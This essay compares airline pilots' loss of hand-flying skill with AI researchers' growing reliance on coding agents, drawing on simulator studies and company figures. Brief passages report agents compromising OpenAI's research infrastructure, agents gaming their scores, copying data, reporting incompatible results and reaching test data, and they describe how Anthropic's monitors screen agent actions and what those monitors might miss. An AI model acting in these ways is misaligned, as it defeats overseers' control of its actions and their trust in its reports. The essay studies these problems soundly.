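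Her team first briefed the pilots on the recovery steps the FAA recommends. The pilots then practised recovering from eight stalls and extreme attitudes, and repeated the last one until they could lower the nose fast enough to keep the stick shaker from going off. In two test runs, the researchers cut the airspeed by 75 knots in five seconds with a sudden tailwind and secretly trimmed the nose up. In one run, the pilots knew that a stall would come when they crossed a landmark. In the other, they thought they had moved on to an experiment about disorientation, and just as the stall began, a researcher asked them to rate their motion sickness on a scale beside the thrust levers. Half the pilots did the surprise run first.

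| Step in the recovery | Pilots who managed it, stall expected | Pilots who managed it, stall unexpected |
|---|---|---|
| Disengage the autothrottle before moving the controls | 11 of 20 | 6 of 20 |
| Lower the nose before any strong roll or rudder input | 16 of 20 | 6 of 20 |
| Lower the nose far enough, and for long enough, to stop the warnings returning | 10 of 20 | 5 of 20 |
| Use trim to help lower the nose | 9 of 20 | 3 of 20 |

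No pilot completed more of the recovery steps when surprised than when not surprised. Lost skill can't explain the difference, because the pilots had practised the recovery minutes earlier. So a surprised crew's poor response in an accident such as Air France 447 is weak evidence that their skill had faded.

All 20 pilots recovered safely, and surprise increased their altitude loss by less than 200 feet on average. When surprised, they took about four seconds to respond instead of two, partly because they were looking at the sickness scale. Even with the warning, half of them did not lower the nose properly. The researchers acknowledged that more thorough training might have made the pilots resistant to surprise.

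### Half an hour of varied practice

Landman told PsyPost (2018) that it was "still not very clear" how to train pilots for surprises. In her next experiment (Landman, 2018), she compared two ways of spending half an hour of practice.

Twenty airline pilots, ten in each group, flew a simulated light aircraft with two propellers. If one engine fails, the thrust from the other makes the aircraft turn and roll. The pilot keeps it straight with the rudder and the ailerons, the panels on the wings that control roll. These controls weaken as the aircraft slows, and below about 80 knots they can't counter the working engine at high power. A pilot who slows down to land and then adds power may lose control.

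Both groups flew 14 short runs with a failed engine or rudder. The control group knew what would fail and repeated the same run several times. The varied group knew only that something would fail, and learned what it was after the first run of each pair. For this group, the researchers mixed the types of failure and changed the timing, the wind and the visibility.

Both groups then took a test they had not practised for. The right engine lost more than half its thrust during takeoff, the rudder later lost most of its effect, and the pilots had to fly a circuit and land. Nine of the ten pilots in the varied group landed on the runway, compared with two of the ten in the control group. Four control pilots lost control in the air, and the other four came down off the runway. When they had slowed to 80 knots, the control pilots had the left engine at 56% of full throttle on average, compared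 with 19% for the varied group. We calculate that a split in landings this uneven would happen by chance about once in 200 tries if the two kinds of practice were equally good.

Half an hour of practice with varied engine and rudder failures seems to have taught pilots mainly about those kinds of failures. The varied group had not become better at hand control, since both groups did equally well on a separate test of precise steering. They also had not clearly become better at handling surprises in general. In another unannounced test, the displayed airspeed drifted away from the true speed by one knot every second. The varied group took 118 seconds on average to identify the fault and the control group took 136, a difference that could easily be chance.

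The varied group's practice was also closer to the test, which may explain some of their success apart from any benefit of unpredictability. The test required pilots to control the aircraft in flight with thrust missing on the right. The varied group had practised this in four runs in which the right engine failed in the air, whereas the control pilots had practised right-engine failures only on the runway, in takeoffs that they had to abort.

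Airlines could get the same benefit by varying their exercises, but only in real emergencies that resemble one of them. In *Relevant Research Assessment Concerning Pilot Response to Unexpected Events*, a 2022 review for the FAA, Hancock, Cruit and colleagues argue that modern aircraft can get into too many states for anyone to write a checklist for each. In an emergency unlike anything in training, pilots would need a general ability to work out what is happening, and Landman's airspeed test gives little sign that varied practice builds it.

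### How long the benefit lasts

Landman tested the pilots straight after they practised, so her experiment doesn't show whether the skill lasts through the months between simulator sessions. *Negative transfer of training* (Landman, Mol and colleagues, 2022) has the same limitation. In that study, 40 airline pilots practised stalls for 30 minutes. Half flew the aircraft past the warnings and into the stall themselves. For the other half, the simulator started from a pause at the moment when the pilot had to respond.

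The researchers expected pilots who practised flying past the warnings to respond more slowly to real ones. The pilots' union objected to the first version of the FAA's slow-flight exercise for the same reason. The researchers found no significant delay. The pilots who had practised this way felt more time pressure in the surprise tests, but they tended to be better at telling real stalls from false ones. As a group, the 40 pilots improved on nearly every measure, but there was no untrained group for comparison, so some of the improvement may have come from getting used to the simulator.

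US airlines may leave up to 24 months between stall exercises. A presentation by Knotts on upset-recovery training lists a NASA-funded study from 2009–2010 that retested 40 airline pilots as an "initial look" at how often pilots need to repeat the training. Laboratory researchers have tested longer gaps under tighter control, but not with pilots. A review by the US research organization MITRE (2021) describes an experiment in which 465 students practised a tracking task for either one hour or eight, then took a break of between a day and two years. Students who practised more did better at first, but after two years the two groups did equally well. In another experiment by the same researchers, students with more training needed proportionately fewer attempts to get back to their old level. Faster relearning would help a pilot returning from leave more than a pilot in an emergency.

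Airline pilots have practised for far longer than eight hours, and Casner's 747 pilots had kept much of their skill at controlling the plane by hand without regular practice. So we can't tell from the student results whether 24 months is too long for airline pilots. The results do suggest that one long course is a poor substitute for regular refreshers.

### What a simulator can and cannot maintain

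In a simulator, pilots can practise what nobody would try with passengers on board, such as a full stall or an engine failure on takeoff, as well as manoeuvres that rarely come up. An industry specialist quoted by AeroSafety World (2010) estimated that crews break off one or two landings in every 1,000 flights, which is less than one a year for a short-haul pilot and one every five to ten years for a long-haul pilot. Casner's pilots had trouble with their speed when they broke off a landing on raw data. A long-haul pilot would get little practice at this on ordinary flights, even by flying them by hand.

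Simulators have maintained some skills badly because they could not reproduce the real situation. For many years they could not imitate a full stall, so airline pilots practised only the approach to one, as a pilot explains in Aviation Week's *Negative Stall Training*. He warned that pilots who get used to a simulator's imperfections can form false beliefs. Landman's stall experiments used a research simulator with an aerodynamic model that extended past the stall.

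Predictability is a problem even in a perfect simulator. According to Inside Science, pilots can often guess what is coming from the pattern of the session. Aviation Week's *Handling Surprises In The Real World* cites David Woods, a professor at Ohio State University, who found that pilots respond to abnormal events faster in simulators than in flight. He thinks a response that takes five to ten seconds in the simulator might take twice as long in the air. Pilots may also do worse on a real flight than studies of skill loss suggest, because nearly all the measurements come from simulators, where pilots know that something is likely to go wrong.

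Simulator sessions are also too infrequent to replace ordinary flying. AOPA's *LOC-I prevention* reports that airlines have traditionally trained pilots in the simulator once a year, and that many now do so every nine months. Ebbatson linked steadier airspeed to practice in the past month. If practice has to be that recent to help, most of it has to happen on ordinary flights.

### What airlines said in 2025

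Sunjoo Advani, president of the consultancy International Development of Technology, presented a survey of airlines' manual-flying policies at a European training conference in late 2025. He prepared the presentation with Kathy Abbott of the FAA. Halldale gives the number of airlines as 22 in one place and 23 in another. The reported figures of 30% and 17% fit 23 better, because they match seven and four airlines out of 23 but no whole number out of 22.

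About 30% of the 23 airlines said they had limited knowledge of how well their pilots fly by hand. If the 23 were a random sample, the share among all airlines could be from about 13% to 53%, by our calculation. But airlines that answer a survey on manual flying are probably more interested in it than most. All the European respondents said they knew their pilots' proficiency. Advani doubted some of these answers because safety departments, rather than training departments, were monitoring the pilots.

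Seventeen percent trained manual flying only in simulators, whereas every European airline also used ordinary flights. Most respondents favoured practice on ordinary flights and many wanted more of it, but they disagreed about whether some of it should be mandatory. The respondents were training managers and chief pilots, so the survey is evidence about policies and opinions. It did not measure how well the pilots flew, and the answers give little support to the "crisis" in Halldale's headline.

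The only measurements of flying that Advani presented were the data on rough rudder use at one airline outside Europe. They include no earlier figure, so they can't show a decline, and the pilots who used too much rudder did not necessarily land badly. He also described a senior examiner who struggled to fly straight and level in direct law, a backup mode in which the computers no longer smooth the pilot's inputs. Pilots fly in that mode only after failures, so the examiner may never have been good at it.

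Advani announced an anonymous follow-up survey for 2026. Anonymity should make it easier for airlines to admit what they don't know.

### Why pilots and airlines avoid hand flying

One comment in the survey was that pilots fear showing up in flight data monitoring. A pilot flying by hand is less precise than the autopilot and so exceeds the airline's limits more often. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a pilot flies ten approaches a month, and that the software flags one in 200 flown on autopilot and one in 20 flown by hand. A pilot who always flies by hand would get a flag about every two months, compared with every 20 months on autopilot. The benefit of practice comes only in an emergency that most pilots never have. Even if the airline never punishes anyone over a flag, a cautious pilot will leave the autopilot on.

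This discourages the least experienced pilots most. A new first officer who hand-flies ten approaches a month and gets flagged on one of them would be flagged every month. Another respondent wrote that less experienced pilots practise less, and asked how they were "ever going to gain the right experience". If weaker pilots practise less, the gap between them and stronger pilots would widen by itself.

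Respondents said that many airlines discourage or forbid manual practice on ordinary flights because managers can see the extra deviations in the flight data but hardly ever the benefit. Advani also pointed to a gap between departments, where the safety department may tell trainers to fix hard landings but the trainers don't know what is causing them.

Simulator time would avoid the flags, but it costs money. Petitt (2018), in *Structural Redesign of Pilot Training for Aviation Safety in Automated Aircraft*, writes that US airlines can design their own training programmes, and so shorten them, if their pilots reach set objectives. She argues that as long as airlines measure safety by the absence of accidents, they will have no figures to show that they need better training. Researchers who design new exercises have to work within the same limits. A session on managing startle, developed for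 EASA and tried by 40 KLM pilots, had to fit the time slot and use the equipment of an ordinary recurrent session.

Long-haul pilots have little opportunity to practise hand flying, even if they are willing and their airline agrees. At three minutes of hand flying per flight, the long-haul captains in Haslbeck's 2014 study would get about 10 minutes a month, compared with 50 for the short-haul first officers. To match that, a captain would have to fly by hand for about 15 minutes per flight, which is possible if they also fly much of the climb by hand. But the captain would still make only a fifth as many landings, often while tired at the end of a night flight, when the FAA's criteria count against practising.

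### How much practice is enough

No trial appears to have assigned airline pilots to different amounts of hand flying and then compared how well they flew months later. Studies that link recent practice to more accurate raw-data approaches compare pilots who already differed in other ways. Landman's experiments varied the kind of practice and held the amount constant.

Without such a trial, anyone who recommends a schedule has to assume how fast skill fades. Leonidov (2025), in *Methods for Preventing the Degradation of Manual Flying Skills*, uses an exponential curve:

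$$R(t) = R(0)\,e^{-\lambda t}$$

Here $R(0)$ is the pilot's skill just after practice, $R(t)$ is the skill after $t$ months without practice, and $\lambda$ is the rate of forgetting. Leonidov, of the airline VietJet Air, wants pilots to practise before they fall below 80% of their initial skill. For cognitive skills, he assumes a loss of about 30% in four months. By our calculation, a pilot would then reach the 80% limit after two and a half months. With a loss of 10% in four months, it would take about eight and a half months, and with a loss of 50%, less than six weeks.

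So the schedule depends almost entirely on the 30% figure. Leonidov credits it to Casner's 2014 study, but Casner's team tested each pilot on a single visit and could not have measured a loss over four months. The four-month interval probably comes from the 1971 experiment that Casner's paper describes, which did not test airline pilots.

Nobody appears to have shown that more hand flying lowers accident rates either. Leonidov counted 73 accidents and incidents between 2010 and 2024 in which crews lost control in flight. Investigators had cited poor manual skill, late recognition or wrong control inputs in 41 of them. But late recognition and wrong inputs can happen to pilots with plenty of practice, and Leonidov acknowledges that the effect of lost skill is difficult to isolate.

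A trial could not easily settle the question, because accidents are so rare. Suppose researchers compared two equally large groups of flights, one with extra hand flying and one without, and that the extra practice cut accidents by a fraction $c$. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, they would need about this many accidents in the group without extra practice:

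$$A = \frac{7.84\,(2-c)}{c^2}$$

If practice cut accidents by a fifth, a study would need about 350 accidents in the group without practice and 280 in the group with it to detect the effect. If practice halved accidents, the study would still need 47 and 24. The FAA and industry working group that reviewed accidents worldwide found only 26 relevant ones in more than a decade.

Researchers could realistically assign pilots at random to fly, say, two or eight raw-data approaches a month on ordinary flights, then test them in a simulator after six months with unexpected emergencies. Haslbeck and Hörmann tested 126 pilots once, so recruiting enough pilots is feasible. The airline would have to let the pilots practise without holding the recorded deviations against them. The FAA will accept a quota for hand flying only if validated scientific evidence supports it, and a trial like this could supply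 some.

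## What researchers now hand to agents, and the evidence on their skills

AI companies publish detailed figures on how much engineering their researchers delegate to agents, but much less on how well those researchers could still do the work themselves. Most of the figures come from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. Both companies measure themselves, and because they sell coding agents, they have a commercial interest in showing that agents do a lot.

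### From writing code to directing agents

A machine-learning experiment begins with an idea, such as a new way to train a model. Somebody then writes the code, launches a training run on a cluster, watches for crashes, finds out why a run failed, analyses the results and decides what to try next. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, people used early chatbots to write snippets of code, which they pasted into their own files. Agents now write whole files, run the code and pass hours of work to other agents.

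OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) sorts the output of the company's agents into six phases of research defined by the nonprofit Epoch AI: deciding what to work on, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating. In January 2026 most of the output was code for research and infrastructure. By August agents were producing more in every phase, with notable growth in technical help and in monitoring training runs. High-level planning was still a minimal share of the output. But the company measured the volume of text, and a decision about what to study next takes only a few sentences, so agents could influence such decisions more than planning's share of the text suggests.

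Researchers can now delegate most of a debugging task to an agent. At Anthropic, a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude access to the cluster and little more than some text about the incident. Claude tested one setting at a time, found the debugging flag that caused the crashes, reproduced the fault and confirmed a fix. This took about two hours, and the company estimates that a person would have needed two to three days. The engineer only had to notice the fault, while Claude did the cross-checking and diagnosis, at which several of the Boeing 747 pilots in Casner's study had failed.

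Researchers used to take such failures to colleagues. Several OpenAI teams held office hours to help with broken experiments, but attendance has fallen this year and one team has stopped holding them. Posts to a main internal support channel have also fallen. The specialists who ran the office hours now see fewer failures, so they, like the researchers who no longer come to them, may be losing practice in diagnosis.

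Agents have also designed experiments. In April 2026 Anthropic published a project in which agents worked on an open question in AI safety, whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score was the share of the gap closed between the weak supervisor's performance alone and the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. Two researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 cumulative hours, about ten times what two people work in a normal week. People chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and the result did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models.

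Both companies describe the remaining human work in similar terms. At OpenAI, people set research priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system. Anthropic says people also decide which results to trust and when an approach is a dead end. Its engineers direct the agents and review their code.

### What the companies count

Anthropic reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. The figure counts lines of production code that the company can attribute to Claude. Anthropic considers it conservative, partly because other software generated some of the remaining lines. The figure also leaves out scripts and experimental code, which make up much of a researcher's work. The company's leaders have estimated the share at 90% or more when they include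 such code.

Business Standard's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs* reports that Claude wrote more than 90% of contributions to Anthropic's codebase in September 2026, a newer figure from the company's filing to sell shares to the public. Infobae's *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (2026) points out that the filing does not define a contribution or show how much of the code reaches production without human changes, so some of the rise from 80% to 90% may come from a change in what the company counted.

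The same caution applies to the amount of code. Anthropic reported that the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, and the filing gives more than 45 times for the third quarter. Either output grew more than fivefold in a few months or the two figures measure different things. Anthropic had already said that the eightfold figure almost certainly overstated the gain in productivity.

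Anthropic's R&D Automation Index, introduced in September, tries to measure work instead of lines of code. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, the index uses Epoch AI's scale, which runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human involvement). At AL3, an agent does large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4, which Anthropic calls "leads", it completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. In August, Claude led (AL4) 26% of the company's AI research and development. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, so about two-thirds was at AL3, and none was at AL5.

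The trend is steep, though news accounts differ on where it started. Mint reports less than 1% in February, while *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, a Reuters report in The Business Times, gives 1% in March. Anthropic based its ratings on Slack messages and other internal documents, so the index may miss thinking that nobody wrote down.

| Company | Period | Figure | What it counts |
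|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | May 2026 | Over 80% | Lines of merged production code that the company can attribute to Claude |
| Anthropic | September 2026 | Over 90% | "Contributions" to the codebase, which the filing does not define |
| Anthropic | August 2026 | 26% | Research and development work that Claude "leads" while a person supervises |
| Anthropic | August 2026 | 6 to 1 | Working hours of agents that employees direct interactively, against the employees' own hours |
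| OpenAI | Mid-August 2026 | 3.1 to 1 | Agents' running time in the research organization, against human working time |
| OpenAI | January to July 2026 | Over half | Successful tasks worth four to eight hours of human work in which a person stepped in |

The two ratios of hours are not comparable because the companies count different agents and different staff. Anthropic's ratio comes from a report on its own workforce. Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* notes, from the same report, that agents spend about 80% of their session time waiting for a person to respond. If the six-to-one figure includes this waiting, the agents were active for about 1.2 hours for each hour an employee worked.

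METR, an outside nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had about 11 weeks of access to Anthropic's internal data and staff, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. It estimated that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives METR's range as 1.3 to 3 times and reports that METR attributed roughly 80% of the acceleration to AI. METR also found that Anthropic's researchers use AI mainly as an assistant, which agrees with the index.

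METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so readers cannot check how METR reached its conclusions. METR still criticized the company, concluding that its public risk report in August had understated the acceleration. The assessment covers the pace of model development and does not test what the researchers can do without agents.

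### How often people step in

A person who corrects an agent practises some of the skill that the agent has taken over. OpenAI found that people intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. It used an automated classifier to judge the outcomes and excluded uncertain cases. An intervention could range from spotting a subtle error in the analysis to telling the agent to continue, so the figure does not show how much skill people used.

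Over the past year, Anthropic staff have corrected, redirected or taken over from Claude less and less often. In May 2026 Claude succeeded at 76% of the tasks that were most open-ended, compared with about 26% half a year earlier. Another copy of Claude judged these sessions and counted one as a success only if Claude clearly completed the task without needing corrections.

Fewer corrections could mean that the agents make fewer mistakes or that people catch fewer of them. The agents have improved. In one test, Claude must make a small training program run faster while passing fixed correctness checks, so no human reviewer affects the score. Its average speed-up rose from about 3 times in May 2025 to 52 times in April 2026. But researchers could also learn to check a reliable agent less, as pilots may with a reliable autopilot.

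Some of the checking is automated too. About 30,000 agents were working on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time in August. A monitor screened every action before the agent carried it out, and blocked about one in 47,000. A second system flagged about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, which passed on about 50 to people. Anthropic designed these systems to catch dangerous behaviour, so they might miss an agent that quietly tests a model on its own training data and gets a falsely good result.

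Anthropic has an automated reviewer that checks proposed code changes for ordinary bugs. The company calculated that the reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its public website. People still review code, but agents now write it so fast that human review has become a bottleneck.

### What staff say about themselves

One Anthropic employee said it had been about five months "since I last wrote any code myself". In the 1971 instrument-flying experiment, trainees had forgotten a practically important part of their procedures after four months without any practice. But the employee presumably still reads code and tells agents what to write, which should preserve some of the skill.

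Another employee described days when everything breaks and wrote, "I have no idea what I've been up to anymore". This person may still be a capable programmer but had lost track of the work, as a flight crew can lose track of what the autopilot is doing. Anthropic chose both quotations from internal discussions, and they represent only the two people who wrote them.

In March 2026, 130 Anthropic research employees compared their output using the company's newest model with what they would have produced without any AI, and the median estimate was about four times as much. Anthropic expected the true gain to be somewhat lower. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, by October staff who used Anthropic's most capable internal model rated themselves about 12 times as productive. METR treated those answers as very weak evidence, because people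 gave them with little effort and because one person's gain does not speed up the whole company by the same amount.

The 12 does not contradict METR's estimate that the company was moving about twice as fast. If agents made half of the research process 12 times faster and left the other half unchanged, the whole would speed up by

$$\frac{1}{0.5 + 0.5/12} \approx 1.8$$

A loss of skill would push these self-ratings up. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a researcher produces 40 units of work a month with agents and could produce 10 without them, a fourfold gain. If the researcher loses skill and could produce only 8 alone, the gain rises to fivefold although output is still 40. The question also asks people to estimate how well they would work unaided, which someone who has not written code for months is poorly placed to judge.

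In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and concluded that a staff survey on model use gave little evidence about the overall risk. It objected to the survey's sample size, wording and coarse questions, and cited its earlier research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers. Airline pilots expressed more confidence in their raw-data flying than their simulator grades justified. Researchers' reports on their own skills would therefore be weak evidence even if somebody had asked for them directly.

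Anthropic has also compared its staff's judgement with its models'. It asked Claude models what they would have done next at 129 moments when a researcher had chosen a direction that turned out to be a detour. A judge that could see how each session ended preferred the model's suggestion 51% of the time for the best model of November 2025, and 64% for the best model of April 2026. The human choices were the same in both comparisons, so the increase reflects better models and can't show whether people got worse. In another 127 cases, where the researcher had chosen well, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time.

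NDTV's *Entry-Level Tech Hiring Is Slowing At Anthropic. Its Report Explains Why* reports that the junior share of Anthropic's technical hires fell from 27% to 9%, and that hiring managers now put autonomy and judgement ahead of specific technical expertise. One engineer described "an army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention". Setting up, directing and supervising AI made up 22% of interactive AI sessions in spring 2026, up from 10% the previous autumn. These findings indicate which skills the company now values and which its staff use more, but not what has happened to the staff's older skills.

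### Skills that researchers have measured

Anthropic ran a randomized trial to test whether people learn less when an AI assistant helps them. According to Scientific American's *Is AI ruining our skills?*, 52 software engineers did a basic coding task with access to the web and to instructions, and half of them also had an AI assistant. In a quiz afterwards on what they had learnt, the assisted engineers averaged 50% and the others 67%. The assisted engineers did particularly badly on questions that asked them to find errors in code. Because the engineers were assigned at random, the assistant is the likely cause of the difference. But the trial measured how well people learnt something new, so it can't show whether experienced engineers forget what they already know.

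The closest measured parallel to pilots' loss of skill comes from doctors in Poland. A study published in The Lancet Gastroenterology and Hepatology in October 2025 followed specialists who had each performed at least 2,000 colonoscopies. Their clinics introduced an AI system that marks adenomas, a type of precancerous growth, on the live image, but the specialists had it only on some days. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of colonoscopies in the three months before the system arrived, and in 22.4% of those they performed without it in the three months after, a fall of about a fifth.

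The study was observational, so the doctors' exposure to AI may not be the whole explanation. It compared different patients at different times, without assigning them to the periods at random. If the patients examined without AI after the change were younger or healthier than the earlier ones, the doctors would have found fewer adenomas even if their skill had not declined. Yuichi Mori, who co-wrote the study, says that other researchers need to confirm the result.

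Even if AI did cause the fall, the doctors may not have lost any skill, since they still performed colonoscopies without AI on some days. The study suggests that people who get used to such tools become less motivated and less focused when they work without them. A doctor who expects a marker on the screen may search less carefully when it is missing. Testing the doctors on recorded images might show whether they had lost skill or were searching less carefully, since people usually try hard when they know they are being tested.

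A 2018 study by Tapani Rinta-Kahila, an information-systems researcher, and his colleagues comes closer to showing forgetting. It examined a group of accountants who had used an automated accounting system, without AI, for more than a decade. When they lost the system, they could no longer do several routine tasks. Accounting is more like research engineering than colonoscopy is, because it consists largely of procedures done on a computer. But the accountants had relied on their system for far longer than anyone has relied on coding agents.

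None of these studies followed experienced AI researchers. To find out whether they are losing skill, a company could give them similar debugging and analysis tasks to do without agents every few months. It would have to start with people who still do much of this work themselves, because tests begun later would miss any skill already lost.

### When a company restricts its own models

Researchers may lose some of their tools at short notice. On 20 July 2026, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI temporarily shut down the service that ran its training environments, then restored it with much tighter restrictions. It also paused reinforcement learning, a kind of training by trial and error, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. On 7 August it found signs that a new model, Astra, might have critical hacking capabilities, and restricted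 it to more secure environments.

Over the next week, the computing power that OpenAI's teams used for reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by another 59%. Their use on other models rose by 17%, which offset about 85% of that drop. We calculate that the total fell by only about 2%, so the teams mostly kept working by switching to other models.

These restrictions applied to training, and OpenAI did not report that any researcher had to go back to writing code by hand. But a company that can confine its newest model overnight can also withdraw it from the researchers who use it as an assistant. Those researchers would probably still have an older model, so they would have to do by hand only the work it does badly, which is likely to be the hardest part.

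## Which lessons from the cockpit apply to research, and which do not

Pilots who lose the autopilot have to fly the aircraft at once, but researchers who lose their agents can usually wait. Writers still compare the two jobs. Schwab advises developers to stay in practice one level below the tool, much as VanderBurgh advised pilots to step down a level of automation. Schwab recommends reading every line of a change before accepting it, sometimes writing the test before the code, and putting the assistant aside when something seems wrong. In *A Lesson From the Cockpit* (2026), Subbu Allamaraju begins by complaining that evidence on AI and productivity is thin and that developers' impressions don't match the measurements.

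Others use aviation to defend AI coding tools. In *the one about codex*, Visser, who works for OpenAI, compares his decision to "go all in on AI coding tools" to a morning he spent using his aircraft's autopilot, which gave him time to read its manual in the air. Midas Tools, in *The 747 Problem*, argues that the usual comparison is backwards, because a pilot is locked into one job and a developer is not.

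Academic writers are more cautious. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) calls aviation the best-established template for loss of skill, but notes that the evidence on software engineers is limited to usage data and self-reports. Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, cite several of the pilot studies but warn that they do not establish the same effect in people who check AI research.

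Whether a cockpit finding applies to research depends on whether research shares the conditions behind it.

| Condition | Airline flying | Research with agents |
|---|---|---|
| A person must be able to take over | Yes, because an aircraft cannot stop in the air | Seldom at once, but a person has to judge the results |
| Time available | Seconds to minutes | Usually days |
| Failure announces itself | Often, with an alarm | Crashes do, invalid results don't |
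| People mastered the skill first | Yes, for most pilots in the studies | Yes for experienced researchers, less so for beginners |
| A fixed standard of competence exists | Yes, such as one dot on an instrument approach | No |
| The automation's limits are stable | Yes, for a given type of aircraft | No, they move with each new model |
| The skill stays the same | Mostly | No, languages and tools change |

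### How much time researchers have

The crew of Air France 447 had 46 seconds between the autopilot disconnecting and the continuous stall warning. A researcher whose agent fails at midnight can leave the problem until morning, give it to another model or ask a colleague. The delay may waste expensive computing time, but it puts nobody in danger. Unlike airline crews, researchers doing ordinary work don't need skills they can use within seconds. In Landman's study, pilots surprised by a stall took about two seconds longer to respond than pilots who expected it, which would make no difference to somebody debugging a training run.

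The exception is containing an agent that is doing harm, as OpenAI had to do in July when its agents compromised its research infrastructure. A small group of staff could train for such emergencies, as flight crews do, so that not every researcher would have to.

Extra days do not help people who need months to regain a skill. Gan and Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University and a researcher at the AI safety organization Redwood Research, calculate how much skill an organization must hold in reserve for the day its automated checker fails. Suppose its staff need skill $K^*$ to check the work unaided, a fraction $q$ of their skill survives each period, and new training takes $L$ periods to help. If no training is already under way, and the unaided checking does not itself maintain skill, the staff must start with at least

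$$K = \frac{K^*}{q^{L-1}}$$

If 90% of skill survives each period and training takes four periods, this comes to $1/0.9^3$, or about 1.37 times the minimum. An organization whose staff are at the minimum when the checker fails will fall below it before retraining helps. The 90% and the four periods are invented, because nobody has measured either for researchers.

Gan and Gan add that an organization needs little or no reserve if it can safely delay the decision or use a second, independent checker. Most research decisions can wait, but a company hurrying to release a model may not want to wait.

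### An invented example: three points from leaked data

Some cockpit failures are silent, as when Asiana 214's autothrottle stopped controlling the speed. Research code can also fail silently, and *scicode-lint* (2026) describes errors that produce plausible but wrong results as the most dangerous kind in scientific code. One common error of this kind is data leakage, in which information from the test data reaches the model during training. Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), cited in *scicode-lint*, found that leakage had affected 329 papers in 17 fields.

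Agents also produce misleading results in other ways. In *ResearchGym* (2026), a test of agents on real AI research tasks, one agent could not generate the data it needed, so it copied data from an earlier run. Another reported scores of 79.0% and 79.26% for one method, although the two scores required incompatible settings.

In this invented example, a researcher asks an agent whether adding a batch of web text to a language model's training data improves its reasoning. The agent reports that the score on a 2,000-question test rose from 70% to 73%. But 200 of the questions, with their answers, were in the new text. The model memorized them and now gets all 200 right instead of 140. Its answers to the other 1,800 questions have not changed. If a share $f$ of the test leaks, and the model would otherwise have answered a share $a$ of it correctly, memorizing the leaked part adds

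$$f(1-a) = 0.1 \times 0.3 = 0.03$$

to the score, which is the three-point gain.

The researcher has to handle this fault in the same four steps as Casner's pilots. Nearly all the pilots noticed that an instrument was wrong, but the researcher may not notice anything, because nothing has crashed and everybody hoped for a gain. A routine significance test supports the result, since chance would produce a gap this large only about 4% of the time. Retraining the model would give 73% again. The researcher will be suspicious only if they expected a different result, perhaps because similar batches of text had added half a point. Engelhardt (2026), in *A Tool-Invariant Framework for Teaching and Assessing Computational Methods*, recommends that physics students predict a result before they delegate the calculation, so that they can compare the two.

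Reading the agent's notes may also help. *Infinity Machine* (2026), an account of a self-improving research agent, describes four incidents in which agents gamed their scoring. In two of them, the agents had described the exploit in their own reports before the operator found it in the scores.

Cross-checking works only if the second source does not share the fault. When Casner's team blocked the pressure sensors, every airspeed display showed the same wrong speed. Likewise, another agent that scores the model on the same 2,000 questions will get 73%. The researcher needs enough questions that the model cannot have seen. With 500 new questions, the difference between the two scores has a standard error of about 2.9 points, so a real three-point gain would be hard to tell apart from no gain. An out-of-practice researcher might run this check, see a two-point gain by luck and feel reassured.

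To diagnose the leak, the researcher could tell an agent to search the new text for the test questions. Suppose the search looks for exact matches and finds only 30 of the 200, because the rest are slightly reworded. Thirty leaked questions would explain less than half a point, so the researcher might wrongly conclude that the other two and a half points are real. It would be better to check where the 60 questions that the model newly got right came from, since they all appear on one website in the new text. An agent can do either check in minutes, but somebody has to know which one would show whether the gain is real.

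Test questions can also leak in through a base model that someone else trained. Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, found that some publicly released base models, which other teams build on, could reproduce complete test questions and reference answers. When they gave the leaked examples no credit, some models' scores fell substantially and the ranking changed. A researcher who had switched to such a model could find no test questions in their own training text and still have a leak.

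Pilots and researchers have to act on a diagnosis in time to avoid the consequence. Most of Casner's pilots worked out that an altimeter was lagging, but 12 of the 16 had left their altitude. By the time the researcher finds the leaked questions in the training text, colleagues may have begun training a larger model on it. The researcher then has to remove the questions, retrain, and trace every other result that depended on that text.

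Researchers have an advantage over pilots because they can often undo a mistake. Queen, Ciucă and colleagues (2026) report in *DiscoveryAgent* that their research agents gained access to test data while developing a model. Separate audit agents, which people can use to ask questions about the records of the work, exposed the problem. The team found the round where it happened, restored an earlier saved state, tightened the restrictions on the agents and reran the affected research.

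### Which skills fade, and in whom

Researchers can take little reassurance from Casner's finding that pilots' hand control was mostly intact, because research involves hardly any hand control. Writing code is a cognitive skill, more like the instrument procedures that trainees partly forgot within months.

The other half of Casner's conclusion, that diagnosis fades before routine execution, probably does apply to research. Gardlin and Sitterley thought that people keep a skill better when the task shows them what to do next. A programmer who forgets a bracket gets an error message with the line number, but no message prompts a researcher to ask whether the test data leaked. So we expect researchers who go back to writing code by hand to be slow at first but to produce working programs, and to still omit the checks they have forgotten.

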